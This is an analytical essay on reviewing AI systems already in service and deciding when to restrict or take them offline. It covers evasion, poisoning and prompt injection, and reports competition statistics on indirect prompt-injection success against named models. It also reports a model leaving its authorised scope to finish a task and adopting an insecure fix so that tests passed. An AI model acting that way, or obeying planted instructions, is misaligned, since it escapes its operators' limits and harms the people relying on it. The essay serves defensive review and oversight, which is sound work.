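# Security review of AI systems already in operation, and when to take them offline

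## Why AI systems are reviewed after they have gone into service

A retroactive review assesses whether an AI system already in service should keep running as it is. The reviewer may be a regulator or the operator, which is the organisation that uses the system in its own work and is often not the vendor that built it. The review covers security, meaning how easily an attacker could make the system misbehave and how much harm would follow. Depending on the findings, the operator leaves the system alone, repairs it, requires human approval for more of its actions, or takes it out of service temporarily. Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) made an early case for such reviews, and much of what follows starts from that proposal.

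AI systems are reviewed after they have gone into service partly because there is a backlog of tools that were deployed without a security check. In World Economic Forum surveys, the share of organisations with any process for assessing the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. But a check introduced in 2026 for new purchases does not cover the tools an organisation already had. In the 2026 survey, 40% of organisations reported periodic reviews and 24% a single assessment. These figures concern checks before deployment, so they are weak evidence of how many operators reassess systems that are already running.

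### How an approval goes out of date

Even if the operator tested the system properly, the approval was a judgement about one model, with certain permissions, facing the attacks known at the time.

New attack techniques can defeat a defence that the operator tested in good faith and found sound. A cipher can come with a mathematical proof that it is secure under stated conditions, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work in practice.

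The model may change too. Many operators send requests over the internet to a model that the vendor hosts, and the vendor can alter that model without changing its name or version number. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite earlier measurements in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. They also ran a small test with 25 programming prompts and seven of Anthropic's Claude models. One database function passed every check on one day and failed a check for safe encoding on the next. They suspect that the vendor changed something without announcing it, but chance could equally explain the result, since they ran each prompt only three to five times and some prompts passed in one run and failed in another. Vendors rarely disclose enough for an operator to tell which explanation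 is right.

An upgrade the vendor announces openly raises a similar problem. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misbehaviour rates fell in five families and rose in four, most clearly in Grok (by 22.8 percentage points) and GPT (by 14.9). This suggests that approval of one version should not pass automatically to the next, although the scenarios involved no attacker and so do not show that the newer models were easier to attack.

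Finally, a system can become more dangerous even if its model stays the same. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools without a person directing each step. An agent's privileges, meaning the data, tools and controls it may use, tend to grow. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) introduces the term "agentic authority drift" for this. For example, somebody may connect a tool that can write as well as read, expand the access a credential gives, or remove an approval step that was slowing people down. An inventory of the model and its software would not show these changes.

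On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber-security agency, and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on agents. The version from ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, includes a hypothetical case of how damage builds up. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it evaluates those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time other agents start acting on the purchasing agent's outputs without checking them. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody considered risky, and gains all of the agent's privileges. The attacker can then modify contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under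 a trusted agent's name.

In that story, the original approval may have been careful about the minor tool itself, but the mistake was to treat it as permanent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that fixed permissions suit autonomous agents badly because an agent's context, dependencies and risk can change while it acts. According to *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that operate ordinary software, changes in an agent's surroundings, such as a redesigned screen, a new permission prompt or an altered tool interface, can make an earlier evaluation out of date. The agencies behind the joint guidance therefore recommend continuous evaluation, and they want operators to use it to decide both when an agent may do more and when to roll back its autonomy and access.

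### Three kinds of AI attack

An AI attack is a deliberate manipulation of an AI system's inputs, data or model that makes the system serve the attacker's purposes. Three kinds of attack come up often in this subject.

An attacker can manipulate the inputs to an AI system. In the standard example, someone puts a few pieces of tape on a stop sign. A person still reads it as a stop sign, but a self-driving car's software classifies it as a green light. Comiter explains that an image classifier learns brittle patterns of pixels from a finite set of examples. The examples may include stop signs in rain, at night and from odd angles, but they cannot include every arrangement of tape, and the attacker needs only one that breaks the pattern.

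The attacker also does not need to break into anything. An attacker who has a copy of the model can use standard optimisation software to find a suitable change to the input. Without a copy, the attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, and attacks that work on the substitute often work on the original. If that fails, the attacker can use trial and error on the live system. NIST calls this kind of attack evasion.

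In a **poisoning** attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself so that the system misbehaves in ways the attacker chose. In a toy example from the Belfer Center report, a face-recognition lock should open for Alice but not for Bob. If an attacker replaces some of the training pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob, the lock opens for Bob. Large language models give attackers more opportunities because they learn from huge amounts of internet text. NIST describes attackers buying web domains that appear in a published list of training sources and replacing the content. A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears, which makes the poisoning hard for a reviewer to detect, since ordinary tests will not contain the trigger.

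**Prompt injection** came to prominence after 2019, with the spread of language models. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an agent that monitors a company's email might open a phishing message containing an instruction to download malware, and do so. The name recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing the query so that the database never treats the user's text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's cyber-security agency, the NCSC, explains that this fix does not work for language models because they have no internal boundary between data and instructions. They only predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. The NCSC thinks it very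 possible that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated.

Comiter had already reached a similar view about manipulated inputs and poisoning, which in 2019 looked like weaknesses of the learning methods themselves rather than programming errors a vendor could correct. If that is right, a reviewer can rarely declare a running system invulnerable. It is more useful to judge whether the system is vulnerable enough to matter, given what it does.

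### Comiter's compliance scheme

Comiter was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Harvard and a non-resident fellow of the Belfer Center, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School, when the centre published the report in August 2019. The report's main proposal is a set of "AI security compliance" programmes, modelled on PCI compliance, the security rules for businesses that handle card payments. The programmes aim to make attacks less likely and to limit the harm from those that succeed. Comiter does not expect compliance to stop every attack, any more than it does in ordinary cyber security. The obligations fall into three stages.

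In the planning stage, the operator carries out a suitability test, which uses five questions to decide how much AI use is acceptable in the application. The answer can be full autonomy, a mix of AI and human control, or no AI. The operator also reviews how it collects and shares data. For example, an air force that trains a classifier on radar signatures of enemy aircraft should remember that the enemy can change how those aircraft look on radar. For critical applications, the operator should not share the data by default.

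The implementation stage mostly involves protecting the datasets, models and system details that would help an attacker. Comiter calls these "soft" assets because organisations often guard them far less carefully than passwords. Operators should also watch for signs that somebody is preparing an attack, though these can be hard to tell from legitimate use. A user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times may be a developer running tests or an attacker looking for a version that gets through.

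In the mitigation stage, operators assume that some attacks will succeed, so they write response plans in advance and map which of their systems share data or models. One precedent in the report shows why a plan needs people, although it was not strictly an attack on AI. After the 2019 mosque shooting in New Zealand, Facebook's software automatically removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million known uploads of the video, and the company had to find other means for the remaining 300,000.

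### The retroactive clause

Comiter's advice reads as if it were meant for systems not yet built, but the passage on suitability tests ends by addressing systems already in use. Because AI is already deployed in critical areas, Comiter argues, operators and the appropriate regulators should apply the tests to those systems retroactively. Operators or regulators should then use the results to determine whether any system is "too vulnerable to attack for safe operation" with its current level of AI use. They should promptly update any system that fails and, in certain cases, take it offline until the updates are complete.

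The phrase about the current level of AI use makes vulnerability relative to autonomy, so the same model might be acceptable when it advises a human and unacceptable when it acts alone. This suggests that reducing the level of AI use should be among the remedies, yet the clause names only updates. "Update" is more sensibly read as covering changes to the whole system, including its safeguards and the amount of human control. If it meant only a correction that removes the weakness, some systems would go offline and never return, because the report holds that no perfect technical fix exists for AI attacks. Comiter's account of the suitability test also supports the broader reading, since the test can end anywhere between full autonomy and no AI.

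### What regulators would do

Comiter gives regulators a mainly supportive role in the tests. They would publish guidance on how to run them, write specific tests for fields that need closer oversight, and advise operators who ask.

Compliance with the wider scheme would be mandatory for government uses of AI and for companies that sell AI systems to the government, with waivers where an attack would have no effect. In the private sector, it would be mandatory only for high-risk uses, where an attack could have severe consequences for society or public safety. The report's examples include self-driving vehicles and content filters. Compliance would be optional for lower-risk uses. Existing bodies would do most of the enforcement. For example, the US transport department could oversee vehicles, and the Department of Justice could make compliance a condition of its grants to police forces.

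Operators would also have a reason to cooperate. If an attack occurs, regulators should consider how seriously the operator took its suitability test, and may be more lenient if it made a good-faith effort to reach an informed decision than if it ignored the test. This incentive seems sound for a new system, but less clearly so for a running one. An operator that tests a live system, finds it badly exposed and keeps it running has created a written record of what it knew. Leniency for the test alone would reward that operator, but severity would discourage others from testing. Comiter does not say how regulators should weigh these risks, though the report's standard elsewhere is "reasonable efforts", which suggests that testing without acting on the result would not be enough.

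The Belfer Center report concedes several drawbacks. The most serious is a conflict between security and openness. Outsiders check whether a system is fair by examining its data, methods and model, but publishing those is close to the worst thing an operator can do for security. Comiter singles out deployed systems that need both, such as software that helps to set bail, and suggests confining audits to a trusted third party. That may work for future audits, but it cannot make a public dataset private again. The more familiar difficulties are that the same rules would have to fit tiny startups and the largest corporations, the technology changes quickly, and companies will complain of the burden or deny that their use is high-risk. Comiter proposes concentrating enforcement on the most dangerous applications and settling for broad, shallow education elsewhere.

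### What the clause leaves open

The retroactive clause is three sentences long and lacks details an operator would need to follow it. It sets no threshold for "too vulnerable", such as a rate of successful attacks, and gives no rule for weighing an easy attack that does little harm against a difficult one that could kill people. It assigns the decision to "the stakeholders or regulators", but does not establish who prevails when an operator wants to keep a profitable system running and a regulator does not. "Promptly" could mean hours or months, and the clause does not identify which cases "in certain cases" covers.

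There is also no provision for doing the system's work while it is offline. This is a security problem because an attacker may want the system shut down. Comiter describes an attack in which the attacker makes a video alarm classify stray cats and blowing trees as intruders until the owners tire of the false alarms and switch it off, and the real intruder comes afterwards.

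## Suitability: five questions put to a running system

Comiter designed the suitability test for people deciding whether to build an AI system. They have to answer five questions:

- Value: what does the system add?
- Ease of attack: how easily could an adversary attack it?
- Damage: how much harm would an attack do?
- Opportunity cost: what does the organisation lose by not using AI?
- Alternatives: could something other than AI do the job?

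The retroactive clause does not adjust these questions for systems already in use, but several of them change once a system is running. The operator can now measure the system's value, the opportunity cost becomes what would be lost by withdrawing it, and the alternative available at purchase may no longer exist. Two examples from the Belfer Center report help show this. Comiter judges AI suitable for a filter that finds extremist content on a social network, but doubts that it is suitable for a military system that identifies an enemy's aircraft from their radar signatures.

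### Value

Before deployment, the operator has to forecast a system's value. Comiter accepts that this forecast will be subjective and asks only that the operator be able to justify it to an auditor. Once the system is running, the operator can check the forecast against what the system does.

In 2019, the evidence on content filters was mostly a count of removals. Comiter cites 21 million pieces of lewd content that Facebook removed in the first quarter of 2018, 96% of which algorithms had flagged. That count does not show how many of the removals were correct. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now publishes a sample-based estimate of precision, which its *Precision* (2025) defines as the percentage of content removed for breaking the rules that really did break them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision at the end of the first half of 2026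 as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means that roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake.

The same performance can look much better with a different denominator. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. A substantial share of its removals could still have been mistakes, because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. A reviewer who wants to know whether the filter makes good decisions should ask for its precision, the share of removals that were correct.

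Precision does not count the posts that a filter misses. Meta accounts for those by estimating prevalence, a measure of how much violating content remains on the platform. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to its use of language models.

These figures are useful, but they do not establish the value of Comiter's filter. They cover human reviewers as well as software, and the precision figures combine all kinds of rule-breaking. The measurements can also change for reasons unrelated to the filter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, which the company attributes to changes in reviewer training and in how reviewers label the samples. Meta has also begun using AI to measure prevalence. If the measuring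 model has the same weaknesses as the filter, a manipulated post could get past both, and the operator would overestimate the filter's value.

For the aircraft classifier, a good record is even less informative. Comiter expects a military adversary to save an attack for a moment of extreme importance, to avoid revealing that it has one. The classifier could therefore identify aircraft correctly through years of peace, when nobody is trying to deceive it, and then fail at the start of a war.

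### Ease of attack

Comiter judges ease of attack partly by whether an adversary can get hold of the training data or build a similar dataset. Even if an air force collects the radar signatures for its aircraft classifier itself, encrypts them, and detects every attempt to break in, the enemy can record the same signatures from its own aircraft and train a substitute model to practise attacks on. Comiter concludes that AI may be a poor choice for this task if the reviewer finds the system easy to attack.

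Once a system is running, the reviewer can attack the system itself instead of reasoning about a design, but so can anyone else. A propagandist can upload altered versions of a banned video and see which ones stay up. An enemy that captures a drone may also capture the model stored on it. The original answer to this question is therefore likely to be too optimistic, even if nobody has changed the system.

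A clean record does not show that a system is hard to attack. Comiter points out that a successful attack on a content filter would not set off any alarm, since the content would pass through like any other post. Four years without a known attack could mean that the filter is robust, that nobody tried to attack it, or that attacks went unnoticed.

The likelihood of an attack depends on how easy it is and whether somebody wants to carry it out. Comiter puts likelihood under the damage question, together with the consequences. It is simpler to combine ease and motive in a single probability and limit the damage question to consequences, since a reviewer who considers likelihood under both headings may count it twice.

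### Damage

Comiter's case for the filter depends on the claim that an attack would, at worst, make the filter ineffective, which would be no worse than never having deployed it.

This seems too generous, even for a new filter. An attacker who can make a filter ignore propaganda may also be able to make it remove legitimate posts, a problem that a network without a filter would not have. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what the company calls a very brief period. No attacker was involved, so the incident does not show that such an attack would be easy, but it does show that a faulty filter can cause this kind of harm.

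Once a filter is running, "not deploying it in the first place" is also no longer the right comparison, because people have come to rely on it. The operator may have hired fewer reviewers, and users may report less because they assume somebody is already checking. If the filter fails silently, the network could be worse off than before it had one. Comiter's own background chapter describes content filters as in many respects the only line of defence against extremism online, and the compliance scheme counts them as high-risk. This is difficult to reconcile with the "low collateral damage" in the worked example, unless the example is only about the decision to build.

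I do not think any of this overturns the verdict on the filter.

A filter that an attacker has learned to evade still catches most other material, whereas switching it off lets everything through. But the verdict then depends much more on the lack of an alternative than on the damage being low.

The aircraft classifier is different because a wrong answer can be worse than no answer. If the classifier wrongly labels an aircraft as friendly, the crew may stop checking, whereas a crew with no classifier knows it has to identify the aircraft some other way.

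### The cost of withdrawal and the missing alternative

For a planned system, the opportunity cost is the benefit the organisation forgoes by not building it. Withdrawing a running system also carries the cost of returning to another way of working, such as hiring and training staff or clearing a backlog. Money already spent on the system should not count, because the operator cannot recover it by keeping the system on.

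This cost depends mostly on the fifth question, whether there are alternatives. Comiter advises against choosing AI for the sake of innovation when a good alternative exists at similar cost, but considers the lack of one a reason to use AI despite the risk of attack. AI-based filtering passes this test because it is perhaps the only technique that can handle the volume of posts. Comiter still wants people to audit samples of content by hand to discover attacks, and to review more of it themselves once they find one.

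That plan requires enough reviewers, and Meta has been reducing its use of them. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would give more content enforcement work to AI and rely less on outside contractors once the new systems consistently outperformed its existing methods. People would still handle the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests and that Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

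In November, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarised the Guardian's interviews with Meta employees. The employees described "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff. One tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and says its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations.

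The employees' accounts are anonymous and Meta's figures come from its own tests, so it is hard to tell how well the new arrangement works. On suitability, however, the two sides are partly discussing different things, because Meta could be right that the software is more accurate on average and still lack the people to take over if an attacker found a way around it. The old workforce could not fully replace the new systems either. Meta says they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while it previously covered around 80 languages.

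An organisation can also lose its alternative to an AI system without losing any staff. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, with partner agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power and water supply. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An organisation chart would not show this loss of skills, so a reviewer should ask when the staff last did the job without the system.

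If the lack of an alternative counts in favour of AI, operators have an incentive to remove any alternative to improve their result. A reviewer can accept that a system with no alternative must stay on for now and still require the operator to rebuild one.

### Comparing levels of autonomy

Comiter does not provide a formula for combining the five answers. The Belfer Center report suggests that operators look to the cost analysis of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Since the test is meant to end in a level of AI use, a simple way to follow this suggestion is to calculate a net value for each level at which the system could run:

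net value = yearly value − (yearly probability of a successful attack × damage)

The product in brackets is the expected loss, meaning the average yearly loss over many years or many similar operators. This fits the definition of risk that CISA and ASD's ACSC take from NIST, which combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences.

The formula uses the answers to the first three questions directly. The other two determine the value of switching the system off, which the remaining levels must exceed. If the operator can return to a manual procedure that works, switching off has a value of zero, and the value of every other level is its advantage over that procedure. If the procedure no longer exists, switching off has a negative value. Ordinary mistakes, such as a filter's wrongful removals, should reduce the yearly value because they happen without an attacker.

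### An invented example

In this example, an electricity distributor uses an agent to read reports from its field crews and issue work orders. The company and its numbers are invented. An attacker could hide an instruction in a document attached to a field report, and the agent might then cancel an urgent repair or send the crew to the wrong site. The distributor can let the agent issue orders on its own, require a supervisor to approve each order, or limit the agent to giving advice while planners write the orders. It can also switch the agent off and return to its manual procedure.

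| Level | Yearly value | Attack probability | Damage | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 4.0m | 10% | 50m | 5.0m | −1.0m |
| With human approval | 2.5m | 2% | 50m | 1.0m | 1.5m |
| Advice only | 1.0m | 1% | 5m | 0.05m | 0.95m |
| Off, with a working manual fallback | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

Approval reduces the yearly value by 1.5m because supervisors spend time checking orders while crews wait. But it reduces the probability of a successful attack from 10% to 2%, which saves 4.0m a year in expected losses. The damage from a successful attack stays the same, since a false order that gets past the supervisor has the same effect as one that nobody checked. Limiting the system to advice also makes the damage much smaller, because the planners read the reports themselves and are likely to notice a mistake before it spreads.

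With these numbers, the agent is too vulnerable to act alone but well worth keeping, so the distributor should require approval. If the review had compared only the current arrangement (−1.0m) with switching off (zero), the distributor would have shut down a useful system.

The result depends heavily on how well the supervisors check. Suppose they are busy and approve most orders after a glance, so approval reduces the attack probability only to 6%. The expected loss is then 3.0m, and the net value of approval falls to −0.5m. The advice-only level becomes the best choice, at 0.95m. The two levels are equally good when the attack probability under approval is 3.1%, so the distributor only needs to know whether the probability is above or below that figure.

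Now suppose the manual fallback is gone because the planners who ran it have left, and being off would cost 3m in the first year. Off then has a net value of −3.0m, which is worse than the −1.0m for an agent acting alone. This is a reason to keep the agent running but not to let it act alone, because approval and advice only have the same values as before and both are still much better than off.

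The comparison also depends on the period it covers. If the 3m is a one-off cost of rebuilding the manual procedure, an agent that acts alone and loses an average of 1.0m a year will have lost that much after three years. A review that covers only the first year would miss this. A calculation in weeks is more useful for deciding how long to suspend a system for repair.

### Problems with the method

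The attack probabilities are mostly guesses. No distributor has a record of attacks on work-order agents comparable to the large number of past crashes a road-safety regulator can study. Testers can measure how often an attempted attack succeeds, but the yearly probability also depends on how many people try. Attackers also respond to defences, so even a recorded frequency from last year could be a poor guide.

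Calculating the point at which the decision changes, like the 3.1% above, reduces this problem, especially when the options are far apart. For example, letting the agent act alone is worse than switching it off, with a working fallback, at any probability above 8%, and worse than well-checked approval at any probability above 5%. A reviewer might feel fairly confident about those comparisons. Choosing between approval and advice only is harder, because few people could claim to distinguish a 2% risk from a 4% one. If a successful attack cost 80m instead of 50m, advice only would be slightly better than approval even at 2%. When the decision is this close, the lower level of autonomy seems the safer choice, because choosing it wrongly costs the distributor about half a million a year, while wrongly choosing the higher level could contribute to a loss of 50m.

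Expected values also don't show how large a rare loss could be. A 2% yearly chance of losing 50m has the same expected loss as a certain bill for 1m every year, but the distributor can budget for the bill. Over ten years, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 18%. If a 50m loss would bankrupt the company, a favourable average is little comfort. One solution is for the operator to set a limit on the loss it can bear and exclude any level that could exceed it, whatever its net value. With a limit of 20m, the distributor would have to choose advice only. The 0.55m a year in net value it would give up compared with approval is in effect an insurance premium against the larger loss.

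The problem is worse if many operators use the same product. If ten distributors run the same agent, and one hidden instruction works on all of them, each distributor might correctly calculate a 2% risk of losing 50m. None of their reviews would show that a regulator responsible for all ten faces close to a 2% risk of losing 500m at once, possibly with power cuts across a whole region.

The most serious weakness, in practice, may be that the operator does not pay for all of the damage. Suppose the distributor bears only a fifth of it, and customers who lose power bear the rest. The distributor's expected loss from letting the agent act alone is then 1.0m instead of 5.0m. The agent is worth 3.0m a year to the company when it acts alone, 2.3m with approval and 0.99m when it only gives advice. A distributor that did the sums honestly, but counted only its own gains and losses, would therefore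 let the agent act alone, which has the worst result for everyone together.

Content moderation has the same structure. The operator saves money by employing fewer reviewers, while the victims of propaganda and the people whose posts it wrongly removes bear much of the harm. According to heise online, unnamed sources put Meta's savings from AI moderation in the billions of dollars and say they are mainly meant to help pay for the company's AI investments. Meta denies this. Whatever its motives, Meta would have no particular reason to include most of those harms in a suitability test it conducted for its own purposes.

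### Sector-specific tests

The sector-specific tests and metrics that Comiter wants regulators to write would address some of these objections. An electricity regulator could require distributors to count the damage to customers, and set a standard price for each hour without power. It could also limit the loss that any single agent might cause, and collect incident reports from every distributor as a basis for estimating the probabilities. These measures would deal with the risk that many operators share and with most of the problem of harm to others. They would improve the probabilities less, at least until the regulator had several years of reports.

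It would also take a good deal of work. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) draws on an earlier analysis of 52 guidance documents at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That analysis found, among other problems, that many frameworks give the same advice for very different uses. The new guide collects more than 1,200 resources to help organisations put such advice into practice, but Crichton, Reddy and Ji acknowledge that it has the same limitation and leave the tailoring to later work. This supports Comiter's view that sectors need their own tests. It also suggests that, seven years after the proposal, an operator looking for such a test may not find one.

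The OT guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC gives a short example of a more specific assessment. A fictional operator of critical infrastructure is considering using AI to predict when an industrial generator will need maintenance. Failures cause a lot of downtime and expense, and the operator wants the system to detect them 30 days in advance. Before deciding, it lists what the system would need, including historical sensor readings and maintenance records. It also sets safety and security requirements. The operator must protect the collected data and log any access or changes to it, data collection must not use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, and false alarms must be rare enough not to tire the staff. The system should also reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%.

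This is a better starting point for a later review than a general claim that AI will improve efficiency. Two years later, a reviewer can check whether downtime really fell by 25%. If it fell by 5%, the system's value is lower than the operator expected and may no longer justify even a modest risk. Under the guidance, operators should also consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before turning to AI, which is close to Comiter's question about alternatives.

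However, the example is thin as a security assessment. The only risk it lists is that the operator might replace equipment too early. An attacker would probably prefer the opposite error, in which the system reports that a failing generator is healthy. None of the three success metrics concerns attacks, so a system could meet them all and still be easy to manipulate. The data requirements would help prevent tampering with stored readings, but they set no limit on how often an attack may succeed or how much damage it may do.

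Other parts of the guidance come closer. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators regularly test their AI systems by attacking them, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when performance or safety falls too low. Before the agent goes live, the distributor could write a rule that combines the two. For example, it could send supervisors false work orders during unannounced tests, and limit the agent to giving advice if the supervisors approve more than an agreed share. But the guidance is voluntary, and many running systems will have no such rule. The reviewer then has to choose the criteria when the operator already knows which ones its system would pass.

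## Vulnerability: what counts as too easy to attack

People call an AI system "vulnerable" for several reasons, and a reviewer who confuses them may spend weeks on the wrong test. The electricity distributor's work-order agent shows how five of these reasons differ.

| Problem | Example in the work-order agent | Where a reviewer would look |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | A bug in the program that opens attachments lets an attacker run code | The program's code and lists of known flaws |
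| Weakness in what the model has learned | The model obeys an instruction hidden in a field report | Attack tests |
| Poisoned model | Before the distributor installed the model, somebody trained it to cancel repairs when it reads a certain phrase | The origin of the model and its training data |
| Exposure | Outside contractors can send reports that the agent reads | A list of who can write to each data source |
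| Exploitation under way | An attacker is already sending such reports | Logs, and crews' accounts of which jobs they did |

A software flaw and a learned weakness both give attackers an opportunity they may never use. Engineers can usually trace a software flaw to the faulty lines of code, but no particular line makes a model obey a hidden instruction. A reviewer therefore has to attack the model and count how often it obeys.

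An attacker who has poisoned a model may have left a trigger that attack tests will miss. Exposure depends on the system's surroundings and can change in an afternoon if somebody connects the agent to a new inbox. If attackers are already exploiting the system, the operator should respond to the incident before measuring success rates.

### Misbehaviour without an attacker

An AI system can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the security company Gray Swan tested Beam, a language model that anyone can download and run. The tasks could be finished honestly or by breaking a stated limit. In a hacking exercise, Beam stayed within its authorised scope in all five runs when it could finish the task that way. When it could finish only by leaving the scope, it did so in four runs out of five.

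This is a reason to reconsider how much a system should do on its own, but it is not evidence that the system is easy to attack. OpenAI reports separately on these two issues in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that presents the model's test results. It found that the model resists prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it is less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data.

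Some cases are difficult to classify. In 6 of 44 runs, Beam adopted an insecure fix from an internal forum that made its software pass the tests. This would be an ordinary mistake if a careless colleague had posted the fix, but a successful attack if an attacker had planted it. The reviewer has to find out who can post on the forum, because studying the model can't settle the question.

### A well-defended model with too many privileges

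Suppose the distributor's agent runs on one of the models most resistant to attack, but also holds credentials for the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. It does not need those credentials to write work orders.

The system may well be too vulnerable for its current level of AI use, which is the test in Comiter's clause. This is so even though the model is no easier to manipulate than before, and the system is therefore not very vulnerable in a narrow sense. With well-checked approval, the distributor's expected loss was 1.0m a year. If access to the switches raises the damage from 50m to 500m, the expected loss rises to 10m a year. The distributor would need a model ten times harder to attack to bring the loss back to 1.0m, and removing the credentials is likely to be much easier.

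Privileges can also affect the probability of a successful attack. Permission to change things mostly increases the damage an attack can do, but permission to read things can expose the system to more attackers. For example, if an agent is allowed to read a public web forum, anyone who posts there can try to attack it.

Conversely, a model that falls for almost any hidden instruction might be acceptable for now if it reads only notes typed by the distributor's own planners. The review must record this reason for the model to be acceptable, so that nobody later treats the approval as permission to connect it to outside email.

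### The March 2026 competition

Much of the public evidence on learned weaknesses comes from a competition whose results Gray Swan published in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and findings. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, instead of typing it to the agent. AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI also took part in the work.

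The organisers built 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or shopping systems, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario gave the agent a harmless task and gave participants one place to insert text. To succeed, a participant had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and then give the user an answer that did not reveal it. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios a program checked the action and a language model graded the answer. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

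The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them achieved the attacker's goal, an attack success rate of about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was highest for agents using tools (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). The correlation between capability and attack success was weak and, with so few models, not statistically significant, so buying a more capable model was not a dependable defence.

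Two features of the scoring make these rates look lower than an operator might expect. The first is that an attack counts as successful only if the model also hides the harm. Without that requirement, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is about 16%, roughly twice its headline rate, and resistant models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have rates of 1% to 3%. Concealment matters to an attacker who wants to stay inside a system for months. But if the distributor's agent cancels an urgent repair and mentions it in a summary that nobody reads until Monday, the damage may already be done.

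The choice of denominator also affects these rates, as it did with Meta's removals. Participants could test an attack before submitting it for judging, and the published rates count every try. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. An attacker with a copy of the operator's product could also practise in private, and the operator would then see only the attempts the attacker had already refined.

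### Success rates in late 2026

Newer models have since replaced many of those 13, but an operator may still find one in an old system. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, with rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection describes scenarios in this series that aim at irreversible harm, such as destroying data or sending money. Beam is also taking part in a three-week public bug bounty, in which participants attack agents running in the software customers use.

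The best models have become considerably more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 recorded no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes, but describes the model as more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some cases.

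In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed far more often against indirect attacks than direct ones. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.05% when the attack arrived through the chat and 3.77% when it was hidden in content an agent processed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a failure rate of about 2.9% on indirect attacks for the newer model, but the two tests may not be identical. An operator whose agent reads outside documents should ask for the indirect figure.

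Attack success rates vary much more among models that operators can download. In November, Reflection tested Beam and ten others by planting one fixed message in material the agent read. On the larger of its two tests, with 949 attacked runs per model, the attack never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3, but it succeeded in 3.1% of runs against Beam and 43.4% against Inkling 1T. A short policy telling the agent to ignore such instructions reduced the rate to 0.3% for Beam and 1.1% for Inkling. The tests used a single message that did not adapt to the defence, so they are better for identifying weak systems than for certifying strong ones.

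The rate can also be low because the agent does very little, which makes it hard to hijack. Nemotron 3 Ultra's rate was 1.2%, but with no attack it completed only 61% of its tasks on that test and 22% on the other.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

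1 − (1 − p)^k
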